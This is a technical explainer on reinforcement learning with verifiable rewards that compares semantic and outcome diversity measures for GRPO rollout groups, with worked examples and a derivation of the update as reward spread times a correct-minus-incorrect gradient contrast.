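# Semantic diversity and outcome diversity in sampled reasoning rollouts: how each is measured and whether they predict useful training signal

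## How a group of sampled solutions becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program grades each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely.

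Attempts at one problem can differ in their reasoning (semantic diversity), in their outcomes (outcome diversity), or both. Outcomes differ when some attempts are right and others wrong, or when attempts are wrong in different ways. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that one kind of diversity or the other predicts how much a model will learn from a set of attempts, and some have built training methods on the idea. Their experiments mostly use open models with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

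### Sampling and scoring

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so one problem can yield many different solutions. The solutions vary less when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, examined the first token that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produces when solving school mathematics problems. The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most probable had about 0.000013. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes the probabilities more even at every step, including steps where an unlikely token ruins the calculation.

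A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. An automatic checker (many papers say "verifier") gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. For code, the checker runs the program against tests. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer, compares it with the known answer and ignores the rest of the text, as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes. A rollout can therefore earn 1 despite muddled reasoning, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of a careful argument.

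The rollouts for one problem in one training step form a rollout group of size G. By convention, G is usually 8 or 16, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

### The advantage

Most of the work on rollout diversity uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a descendant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an open mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method, with groups of 64. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect, and compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO does without the second network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout gets a score called its advantage:

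advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts with three correct, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation σ, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(k(G−k))/G for right-or-wrong rewards with k of G correct, or √15/8 ≈ 0.484 here. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by σ gives an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 for each correct rollout and (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77 for each incorrect one. Advantages computed this way always sum to zero across the group.

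| Correct rollouts | σ | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none present |

Bay and Yearick prove that, other things equal, the update from the whole group grows with σ and so is largest at an even split. A lopsided group produces a smaller update even though its rare result gets a large advantage, because only one rollout has that advantage.

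Some systems reward correct and incorrect solutions with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. GRPO computes the same advantages either way, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by σ removes the scaling.

The training step then applies each rollout's advantage to every token in that rollout. Tokens in a rollout with +1.29 become more probable in their contexts, and tokens in a rollout with −0.77 become less probable. This is crude because, as Kim and No point out, a generic opener like "First" receives the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too much at once. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and a penalty called the KL term grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. A group's training signal is the size and direction of the change it produces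 in the model.

### Groups whose rewards all agree

If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0, respectively), so each reward minus the mean is 0. Since σ is also zero, the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero for every rollout. This is called a zero-variance group, and its rewards do not change the model.

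*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied GRPO to safety training. When all eight responses in a group are unsafe, the update does not push the model away from unsafe behaviour, and only the KL term still acts. GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn after the set grew to 1,000. The paper attributes this to a larger pool keeping more prompts with mixed results. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper does not report how many groups had zero variance.

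Zero-variance groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimated how often a group would be all correct or all wrong, using 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, each based on 64 attempts. This happened in 44% of groups at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. No group size would eliminate all of these cases, because the model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

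The remedy that caught on comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. One of its changes to GRPO, called dynamic sampling, discards every group that is entirely right or entirely wrong and keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Before this change, all-correct groups piled up as training went on, so fewer and fewer problems contributed to each update. Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school students, which was the largest gain from any of the changes. But the team added the changes one on top of another, with dynamic sampling last, so we can't tell from this result how much it would add to plain GRPO.

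*Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes the group-relative family of methods as dominant in RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, starts from GRPO and adopts DAPO's filter, but drops the division by σ. With three correct solutions out of eight, each correct solution then gets an advantage of +0.625 and each incorrect one gets −0.375. Unanimous groups still give zero advantages, because every reward equals the group mean.

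### Comparing the texts

Outcomes are easy to compare because the checker marks each rollout. Reasoning is harder to compare, and a training run generates too many rollouts for anyone to read, so researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar meaning close together (Baidya, 2026, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*). The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when drawn as arrows from a common origin. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles, whatever their lengths.

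The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. One minus the cosine serves as a distance, and the semantic diversity of a group is typically the average distance over all pairs of rollouts in it.

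Similarity scores depend on which texts the embedding model learned to place close together. Baidya notes that a model trained on paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct long answer. Similarly, two rollouts that use the same method in different notation could land far apart, while two that use different methods but similar vocabulary could land close together. Embedding models also cut off input beyond a maximum length, so the end of a long solution may not affect its embedding.

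### The two ideas under test

The argument for semantic diversity is that when rollouts reason differently, the checker's rewards can be used to compare their approaches. If eight rollouts repeat one line of reasoning nearly word for word, their rewards give evidence about only that line. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, add that a mathematics problem often has several solutions built on different formulas, so trying more of them raises the chance of reaching the right answer.

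The case for outcome diversity follows directly from how the advantage is calculated. A group updates the model only when its solutions have different outcomes, no matter how much their texts differ.

These ideas can disagree about the same group. Kim and No logged eight rollouts from a 3-billion-parameter model on a word problem about how many glasses of water a man drinks in a week. The correct answer is 26. The rollouts answered 7, 15, 17, 17, 20, 22, 22 and 22, with several distinct bookkeeping mistakes among them, and all eight earned 0 for correctness. Then the researchers made the model start from four different opening words, two rollouts each, and all eight reached 26 by way of four different framings. For someone who wants the answer, this is a clear success. As a training group it is as empty as the first, since eight 1s have no more spread than eight 0s. (The reward in these runs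 also had a small component for correct formatting, so a formatting slip could still have produced some signal.)

Conversely, suppose eight rollouts all set up the same equation, but four then make a multiplication error. An embedding model would probably give all eight nearly identical embeddings, yet σ is at its maximum of 0.5.

The two ideas are partly compatible. Kim and No argue that varied rollouts make a group more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, in which case semantic diversity would help by increasing outcome diversity. The remaining question is whether the variety of reasoning matters among groups with the same σ. If it doesn't, counting the correct answers is enough, and the embeddings add computation without improving the prediction.

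### Signal, gain and variety

A strong update does not necessarily improve the model, so the training signal is distinct from training gain, which is the improvement in the model's success rate after training, ideally measured on problems outside the training set. The variety of solutions that the finished model can produce is also a separate quantity, and it is easy to confuse with the variety within the rollout groups used during training.

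Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct, is the usual measure of both gain and variety. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* for programs that must pass tests. Their model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one try per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If a model solves a problem with probability p per try, Pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1−p)^k, so p = 0.25 gives a Pass@1 of 25% and a Pass@4 of about 68%.

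When results are averaged over several problems, one model can have a lower Pass@1 than another but a higher Pass@8. On a test of two problems, for example, model A might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other, while model B solves each 40% of the time. Model A then has the higher Pass@1, at 45% to 40%, but model B has the higher Pass@8, at 98% to 50%.

Something like a move from B towards A happens in real training. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points while Pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that earlier research found this pattern across algorithms, model families and kinds of task.

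A longer run shows that training updates can continue after accuracy on new problems levels off, while the variety of solutions shrinks. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. After the fifth pass, updates continued and success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on held-out problems from the same source stayed at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

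Their explanation makes it harder to treat mixed outcomes as evidence that a group is useful for training. A mixed group contains at least one correct rollout. One correct rollout out of eight suggests a success probability of around 1/8, and at that rate at least one success in 256 tries is almost certain. So the groups that are sure to produce a signal under GRPO come from problems the model can already solve given enough attempts, and further updates on them mostly make the model repeat the solutions it already favours.

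The meaning of the falling curve is disputed. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but enables it to solve essentially no new ones. The 7-billion-parameter run suggests a less bleak reading. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total did not show the gains.

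## How semantic diversity and outcome diversity are measured

To test whether diversity predicts a stronger update or a better model, researchers need to quantify the diversity of each rollout group. They have proposed well over a dozen measures. Some require an embedding model, some a way to extract the final answer from a solution, and others a second language model acting as judge.

### A group of eight

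A problem from the 2026 AIME asks for the sum of all radii r for which a circle centred at (4, 39) is tangent to the parabola 2y = x² − 8x + 12. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. All 32 reached the two critical values of the distance function, but many misinterpreted them. Nine kept only the radius 9 and four kept only 41. Another six took one radius, counted both its positive and negative values, and got a sum of 0.

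Suppose a training step draws eight rollouts for this problem, with answers 50, 50, 50, 9, 9, 9, 41 and 0. Suppose also that the texts fall into two sets of four, with a cosine distance of 0.02 between texts in the same set and 0.10 between texts in different sets. Small distances are normal because solutions to one problem share most of their vocabulary. Among 403 pairs of Qwen3-8B solutions that gave different answers to the same problem, Liu and colleagues found 308 with a cosine similarity above 0.95, or a distance below 0.05.

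### Average distance between embeddings

The most common semantic measure is the mean pairwise cosine distance. If eᵢ is the embedding of rollout i, then

D = [2 / (G(G−1))] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

A group of eight rollouts has 28 pairs. In the circle example, 12 pairs are within a set and 16 are between sets, so D = (12 × 0.02 + 16 × 0.10) / 28 ≈ 0.066. Computing D takes one pass of the embedding model per rollout, plus 28 cosines, which take almost no compute.

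*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used this measure to compare 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 at different stages of training, with 16 outputs per prompt. Across 15 tasks, D averaged 0.32 for the model before instruction training and 0.12 for the finished reasoning model. These averages are higher than the distances between solutions to one mathematics problem because the tasks include creative writing and summaries.

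Papers that report "semantic diversity" can embed different parts of the rollout. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the reasoning and embedded only the final response, so their figures measure how varied the final responses are. Kim and No deliberately varied the first token, then removed it and embedded the rest to see whether the variation carried through to the remaining text.

Researchers also have to choose which rollouts to include. A group can have a high D because its wrong solutions differ from one another, which is little evidence of how many good approaches the model has. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute D over all outputs and again over only the correct ones, and attribute the gap to variety among the errors. In the circle group, if the three correct solutions all belong to one set, D is 0.02 for the correct solutions and 0.066 for all eight. If one of the three belongs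 to the other set, D among the correct solutions is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.073, which is higher than for the whole group. So the gap can be negative, and D for the whole group doesn't reliably measure variety among correct solutions. The correct-only D is undefined for groups with fewer than two correct rollouts, which includes many groups on hard problems.

### Credit for each rollout

D describes a whole group. To reward diversity during training, a method needs a score for each rollout, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, build one from a quantity they call local mass. Let k(oᵢ, oⱼ) be the similarity between rollouts i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

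- local mass: mᵢ = the average of k(oᵢ, oⱼ) over the other G − 1 rollouts
- diversity of the set: D(S) = the average of g(mᵢ) over all rollouts, where g(x) = −log(1 + x)
- credit for rollout i: sᵢ = D(S) − D(S without rollout i)

A rollout with many close neighbours has a high local mass, which lowers the set's diversity score. A rollout's credit is how much the score drops when that rollout is left out, so a redundant rollout gets negative credit.

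For example, a set of four rollouts might contain three that are nearly the same (similarity 0.98 to one another) and one that differs (0.80 to each of the others). The set's score is −0.636. A rollout's credit is this score minus the score of the set without it. Removing the different rollout lowers the score to −0.683, so its credit is +0.047. Removing one of the three similar rollouts raises the score to −0.620, so the credit for each of those is −0.016. Li and colleagues prove that a rollout's credit always falls as its similarity to any other member of the set rises. Their training method multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to the rollout's advantage.

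In the circle group, each of the eight rollouts has three close neighbours and four more distant ones, so they all have the same local mass (0.934) and the same credit, almost exactly zero. The credits rank rollouts within a group, and they can all be close to zero even when the group contains two distinct kinds of solution.

Li and colleagues present their set score as an advance on pairwise measures because it treats the group as a whole. For solutions to a single problem, though, it ranks groups almost exactly as the mean pairwise distance does. This is because the average local mass is 1 − D, and the curve g is nearly straight between 0.9 and 1, where most similarities between such solutions lie. The curve matters more when the texts differ widely.

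### Counting kinds of solution

An average distance of 0.066 doesn't reveal how many kinds of solution the group contains. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues also report, expresses diversity as an effective number of different texts. The recipe starts from the table of similarities between all pairs of rollouts, divides every entry by G, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, numbers that add up to 1 and show how the similarity divides among independent directions. Then

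Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the texts have the same embedding and G, the number of texts, if all the embeddings are at right angles to one another. Two sets of four texts would score 2 if the embeddings were identical within each set and at right angles between sets. The circle group scores 1.32 because its two sets are still very similar to each other. If all 28 pairs were 0.066 apart instead, the score would be 1.39, so at these distances clumping changes the score only slightly. For comparison, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 responses from the fully trained Olmo models to a grade-school mathematics problem had a score of about 1.3.

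Clustering is a more direct way to count. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, embed 64 solutions to each problem and run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clumps of points without being told how many to look for and labels the leftover points as noise. They then compute the entropy of the cluster sizes:

H = −Σ (|c| / N) ln(|c| / N), summed over clusters c

Entropy is 0 when all the solutions are in one cluster and grows as they spread evenly over more clusters. It is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. If the algorithm recovered the two sets of four in the circle group, H would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

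Noise, meaning solutions that HDBSCAN assigns to no cluster, is a problem for this measure. For the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, an average of 34.7 of the 64 solutions per problem were noise, and the rest formed about 2.5 clusters. Wang and colleagues count noise in N, so the cluster shares don't add up to 1. As a result, a single cluster of 32 solutions with 32 noise points has an entropy of 0.35, while a single cluster of all 64 has an entropy of 0, although both contain one recognisable kind of solution. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, and a rollout group of 8 or 16 is very small for that, which is a good reason to sample 64 solutions when measuring this way.

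### Judging whether two solutions mean the same

Semantic entropy uses the same formula, but its clusters are groups of texts with the same meaning. People can group the texts by hand or with an embedding threshold, and for mathematical reasoning they now often use a language model.

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected about 90 correct solutions to each of 235 AIME questions from a range of models. A language model split each solution into steps, and the open model GPT-oss-120b judged which steps were equivalent. Equivalent steps form one node in a tree, which branches where solutions take different routes. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of other models and with their own checks, and report an agreement of 0.90 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

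The number of pairwise comparisons grows as n², from 28 for 8 samples to 4,005 for 90. Saha and colleagues spent $3,000 on model calls and kept the cost down by building each tree once and reusing it for every model they tested. Trees can't be reused this way during training because each step produces new rollouts. One training run by Hu and colleagues had 350 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Judging every pair of rollouts for the same problem would have taken about 1.25 million calls.

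Saha and colleagues use trees of this kind to compute what they call candidate preference entropy. At a branching point, they take two continuations, compute the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to each, convert the averages into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares. Equal shares give the maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. This requires access to the model's probabilities but no new samples. It measures how strongly a model prefers one prepared continuation to the other, so it doesn't measure how varied a group of sampled rollouts is. To measure that, Saha and colleagues also sampled continuations from each model and computed their semantic entropy.

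### Cheaper comparisons of the text

Hu and colleagues needed measures that they could compute for every rollout in a training run, and chose two that involve no neural network.

Textual diversity is based on BLEU, a score that researchers developed for comparing machine translations with human ones. BLEU counts how many of the words and short phrases in one text also occur in another. For rollout i,

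TD(oᵢ) = the average of 1 − BLEU(oᵢ, oⱼ) over the other rollouts j

The sentences "so the radius is 9" and "so the radius is 41" share four of their five words, three of their four two-word phrases, two of their three three-word phrases and one of their two four-word phrases. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four fractions, which is 0.67, so the textual diversity of the pair is 0.33. Changing one number in a thousand-word solution would have almost no effect on its textual diversity.

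BLEU also penalizes brevity. If one solution is half as long as another, the penalty multiplies its score by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The textual diversity for that comparison is then at least 0.63, even if the shorter solution consists entirely of sentences from the longer one. Some of the measured diversity is therefore just a difference in length.

Equational diversity is the share of a rollout's formulas that no other rollout in the group contains:

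ED(oᵢ) = (number of formulas found only in oᵢ) ÷ (number of formulas in oᵢ)

A solution with ten formulas, three of them unique to it, scores 0.3, and a solution with no formulas scores 0. The program finds formulas by looking for the markers used to typeset mathematics. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of the 95 formulas a person counted. Hu and colleagues consider this accurate enough for a training bonus, which only has to track diversity roughly. The more serious weakness is probably that the program compares formulas as strings of characters, so two solutions that differ only in calling the unknown r or t would share few formulas.

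Together the two measures are very cheap. Training took 29.75 hours with them and 28.46 hours without, an increase of about 5%.

A model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the Olmo models before and after training, a measure based on unique phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean pairwise embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They therefore reported several other measures. One uses a classifier trained to decide whether one statement implies or contradicts another, and another compares programs by their syntax trees, which ignore code layout.

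### Comparing solutions step by step

Long solutions are hard to compare by a single embedding, since one list of numbers has to represent the strategy, the arithmetic and the narrative style all at once. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare summaries of the steps instead:

1. A language model with 14 billion parameters condenses each solution into a short ordered list of steps.
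2. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters embeds each step.
3. Each step of the shorter list is matched with the closest step of the longer one, and the score is the average distance over these matches.

If the shorter list has steps a₁ to aₘ and the longer one has steps b₁ to bₙ, then

RPD = (1/m) × Σ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)), summed over i = 1 to m

Matching the shorter solution's steps to the longer one's keeps the diversity score low when one solution is just a more detailed version of the other, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the score. In a test where each method picked the two most different solutions from a set, a judge agreed that the strategies differed in 53% of cases for this measure and 40% for embeddings of the full text. One-way matching can miss differences in strategy, though. If a long solution tries three approaches and a short one uses only the third, every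 step of the short one has a close match, so the two count as similar.

Ju and colleagues also score a whole group differently, by computing each solution's average divergence from all the others and taking the highest of these averages. If seven solutions are 0.02 apart from one another and an eighth is 0.10 from each of them, the mean over all pairs is 0.04, but the highest average is 0.10. A group with one unusual solution therefore scores high, as they intended, because they wanted to find problems that have at least one alternative approach.

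The measure requires a 14-billion-parameter model to summarize each solution, which is a lot of extra computation when the model in training has only 7 billion parameters. Ju and colleagues used the measure to select a fixed set of training examples, so they had to generate the summaries only once.

### The spread of rewards

The simplest measure of outcome diversity is the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p = k/G is the share of correct rollouts, then σ = √(p(1−p)), which is 0.48 for the circle group. GRPO already computes σ, and the calculation needs only the checker's verdicts. It is a coarse measure, though. In a group of eight, σ is the same whether three or five rollouts are correct, and it doesn't depend on whether the wrong rollouts made the same mistake or different ones.

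A whole batch can be described by the share of its problems that give any signal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL* (a different team from the one that studied the circle problem), write this as

η = the probability, over problems in the training set, that σ² > 0

η is one minus the share of zero-variance groups, so by Bay and Yearick's estimates it is 0.56 for G = 8 and 0.83 for G = 64. η also depends on the reward. If the checker gives partial credit for intermediate answers, eight rollouts that all get the final answer wrong can still have different rewards, and η rises for the same rollouts.

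Wang and colleagues turn the same information into a score for each rollout, equal to 1 divided by the number of rollouts in the group with the same reward. In the circle group, each correct rollout scores 1/3 and each wrong one 1/5. After they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, these become +1.29 and −0.77, the same as the GRPO advantages for three correct rollouts out of eight. With five correct out of eight, the three wrong rollouts get +1.29 and the five correct ones get −0.77. The rarer outcome gets the higher score, whether it is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues use the score only to train an add-on that generates varied rollouts, not to train the model they are trying to improve.

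### Different answers and different errors

A more detailed measure is the number of distinct final answers. The circle group has four (50, 9, 41 and 0). Counting them requires a program that extracts each answer and treats 50, 50.0 and 100/2 as equal. Checkers for mathematics already do most of this, so counting adds very little work.

The number of distinct answers depends on the format of the question as much as on the model. A multiple-choice question with four options allows at most three different wrong answers, and a true-or-false question allows one. A proof or an essay may have no short answer to extract.

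Liu and colleagues concentrate on the wrong answers, and they measure error diversity in two ways. For their analysis of which problems improve with training, they divide the number of different wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers. The circle group has five wrong rollouts with three different answers (9, 41 and 0), so its error diversity is 3/5. For their training method, they use the entropy of the wrong answers:

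H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the wrong rollouts that gave wrong answer k. The shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so H ≈ 0.95 nats. The highest possible value with five wrong rollouts is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, when all five give different answers.

The ratio and the entropy can give opposite results. If seven rollouts are correct and one is wrong, the ratio is 1/1, its maximum, and the entropy is 0, its minimum. The ratio also doesn't reflect how the errors are distributed among the distinct wrong answers. Wrong answers of 9, 9, 9, 41 and 0 have the same ratio as 9, 9, 41, 41 and 0, but the entropy is 0.95 for the first set and 1.05 for the second.

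Liu and colleagues score each wrong rollout by taking −ln pₖ, which is large for rare answers, subtracting H, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of wrong rollouts. In the circle group, each rollout that answered 9 scores −0.27, and the ones that answered 41 and 0 score +0.41 each. The five scores add up to zero. Their method uses the scores to increase the penalty for common errors and reduce it for rare ones.

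Grouping wrong solutions by their answers assumes that the same wrong answer comes from the same mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two solutions can reach the same wrong number through unrelated errors, which makes the measure too low.

Programs have no final number to compare, so Liu and colleagues group failed programs by the type of error they produce when run. For example, invalid syntax gets one label and a crash from adding a number to text gets another. A program that runs to the end but fails the tests gets the label WrongAnswer. The checker already produces these labels, but they are coarse. Five programs that run to the end with five different flawed algorithms all get the same label, so their error diversity is the lowest possible, while five that crash from different types of trivial error get the highest.

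### Answers on a numerical scale

When the task is to estimate a quantity, the distance between answers carries information too. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, train models to predict such things as how long a program will take to run. If the K predictions for one input are p₁ to p_K and the true value is y, the group's score is

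−(average of |pₖ − y|) + (1 / 2K²) × Σ |pₖ − pₗ|, summed over all k and l

The second term is the spread of the predictions. On its own it would reward scattering them as widely as possible, but the first term pulls them towards the true value. Each prediction's credit is the change in the score when that prediction is left out, as in SetPO.

If the true value is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, the group's score is −0.89. Removing the 8 lowers the score to −1.25, so the 8 gets a reward of +0.36, the same as the 4. The 3 gets only +0.11. A reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last, but here it ranks above the 3 because it is the only prediction above the true value.

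This would make little sense for the circle problem. The answer 41 is closer to 50 than 9 is, but a solution that keeps only the larger radius is no closer to being correct than a solution that keeps only the smaller one.

### Group size

Several of these measures change with the number of rollouts even when the model stays the same. The mean pairwise distance stays the same on average, and larger groups give a less noisy estimate of it. The Vendi score can be as high as the group size G, so scores from groups of 8 and groups of 16 aren't directly comparable. Equational diversity tends to fall in larger groups because each formula is more likely to appear in another rollout.

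The ratio of distinct wrong answers to all wrong answers falls particularly fast as the number of rollouts grows. Suppose the circle group were four times as large, with 32 rollouts of which 12 are correct, 12 answer 9, four answer 41 and four answer 0. The ratio would drop from 3/5 to 3/20, even though the errors would be distributed exactly as before and the entropy would still be 0.95.

The ratio therefore also depends on how often the model succeeds, and a high ratio may just mean that the problem is easy. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with two wrong samples can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, while a problem with 30 wrong samples needs 15 different wrong answers to reach 0.5.

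Entropy, by contrast, can be underestimated in small groups. If a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 values, the true entropy is about 3.0 nats, but the entropy measured from five wrong rollouts can't exceed 1.61. Liu and colleagues warn that their training groups of ten may underestimate diversity for problems with many kinds of error.

A larger group is more likely to include a rare outcome. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts is 57% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 16. η therefore rises with G, so comparing it between two training runs means little unless their group sizes match.

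### Solution length

Length matters mainly for the semantic measures. The embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5, which both Wang and colleagues and the error-diversity team used, accepts at most 512 tokens. The grade-school solutions in the first case averaged between about 200 and 300 tokens, so they would usually fit. Qwen3-8B writes far more on harder problems, averaging 5,727 tokens across four mathematics and science benchmarks in *SCOPE-RL*, by Liu and colleagues. A 512-token limit would cover less than a tenth of that text, mostly the part where the solution restates the problem and sets it up. Splitting the text into pieces and embedding each avoids the cut-off but requires choosing how to combine the pieces.

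Small differences also affect these measures less in longer texts. One wrong digit hardly changes the embedding of a long solution or its BLEU score, even if it changes the answer. Step summaries reduce this problem by removing most of the arithmetic, but they can remove the error too.

Outcome measures use only the end of the solution, so length affects them only when a rollout reaches the token limit before giving an answer. That rollout counts as wrong, which is enough to compute σ. For error diversity, researchers must also decide whether to treat "no answer" as an error like any other. If they do, a group in which most rollouts reached the limit looks like a group that keeps making the same mistake.

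### Groups on which the measures part

Suppose there are two extreme groups of eight rollouts. In the first, all eight solve the circle problem correctly, some with calculus, some by completing the square, and some by looking for a double root, with every pair 0.10 apart. In the second, the rollouts are near-copies, 0.02 apart, but four make the same mistake in the last line, so four answer 50 and four answer 9.

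| Measure | Circle group | Eight correct, several methods | Near-copies, four with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Vendi score (maximum 8) | 1.32 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Reward standard deviation σ | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Distinct final answers | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct wrong ÷ all wrong | 0.60 | undefined | 0.25 |
| Wrong-answer entropy (nats) | 0.95 | undefined | 0 |

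Both semantic measures rank the eight correct solutions first and the near-copies last, while the reward standard deviation ranks the groups in the reverse order. Error diversity is undefined for the correct group because it has no errors to compare.

The outcome measures also rank the groups differently. The near-copies have the highest reward standard deviation (σ) of the three groups but a lower error diversity than the circle group. If their four slips led to four different answers, the ratio would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the entropy from 0 to 1.39 nats. σ would stay at 0.50, GRPO would assign the same advantages, and the embeddings would barely change.

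## What the mathematics of the update says

Semantic measures and the spread of rewards can rank the same rollout groups in opposite orders. Bay and Yearick proved in 2026 that the GRPO update has a short exact formula when every reward is 0 or 1, so algebra alone resolves part of that disagreement.

### The update as a product of two factors

Training changes a model by moving its parameters along a gradient. For rollout i, the gradient sᵢ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the logarithm of the rollout's probability rises fastest. Moving the parameters along sᵢ makes the rollout more likely, and moving them the other way makes it less likely.

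For one problem, GRPO weights each rollout's gradient by its advantage Aᵢ and averages over the group:

g = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ sᵢ

Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct, where 0 < k < G, so σ = √(k(G−k))/G is positive. The proof then has three steps.

1. The advantage has only two values. Every correct rollout gets A₊ = (1 − k/G)/σ = (G−k)/(Gσ), and every incorrect one gets A₋ = (0 − k/G)/σ = −k/(Gσ).
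2. Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of the correct rollouts and s̄₋ the average gradient of the incorrect ones. The correct gradients add up to k s̄₊ and the incorrect ones to (G−k) s̄₋, so g = (1/G) × [A₊ k s̄₊ + A₋ (G−k) s̄₋] = [k(G−k)/(G²σ)] × (s̄₊ − s̄₋).
3. Since k(G−k)/G² is σ², the fraction in front is σ²/σ, or simply σ.

The result is

g = σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

With three correct rollouts out of eight, the three advantages of +1.29 add up to 3.87, and dividing by 8 gives 0.48. The five advantages of −0.77 likewise give −0.48, and σ for this group is 0.48. Together, the correct rollouts always have weight σ and the incorrect ones −σ, however many there are of each.

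The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋, called the contrast, sets the direction of the update, towards what the correct rollouts share and away from what the incorrect ones share.

The formula describes the first update on freshly sampled rollouts and leaves out clipping and the KL term. Many implementations average each rollout's gradient over its tokens so that long solutions don't dominate, which changes the meaning of sᵢ but not the algebra.

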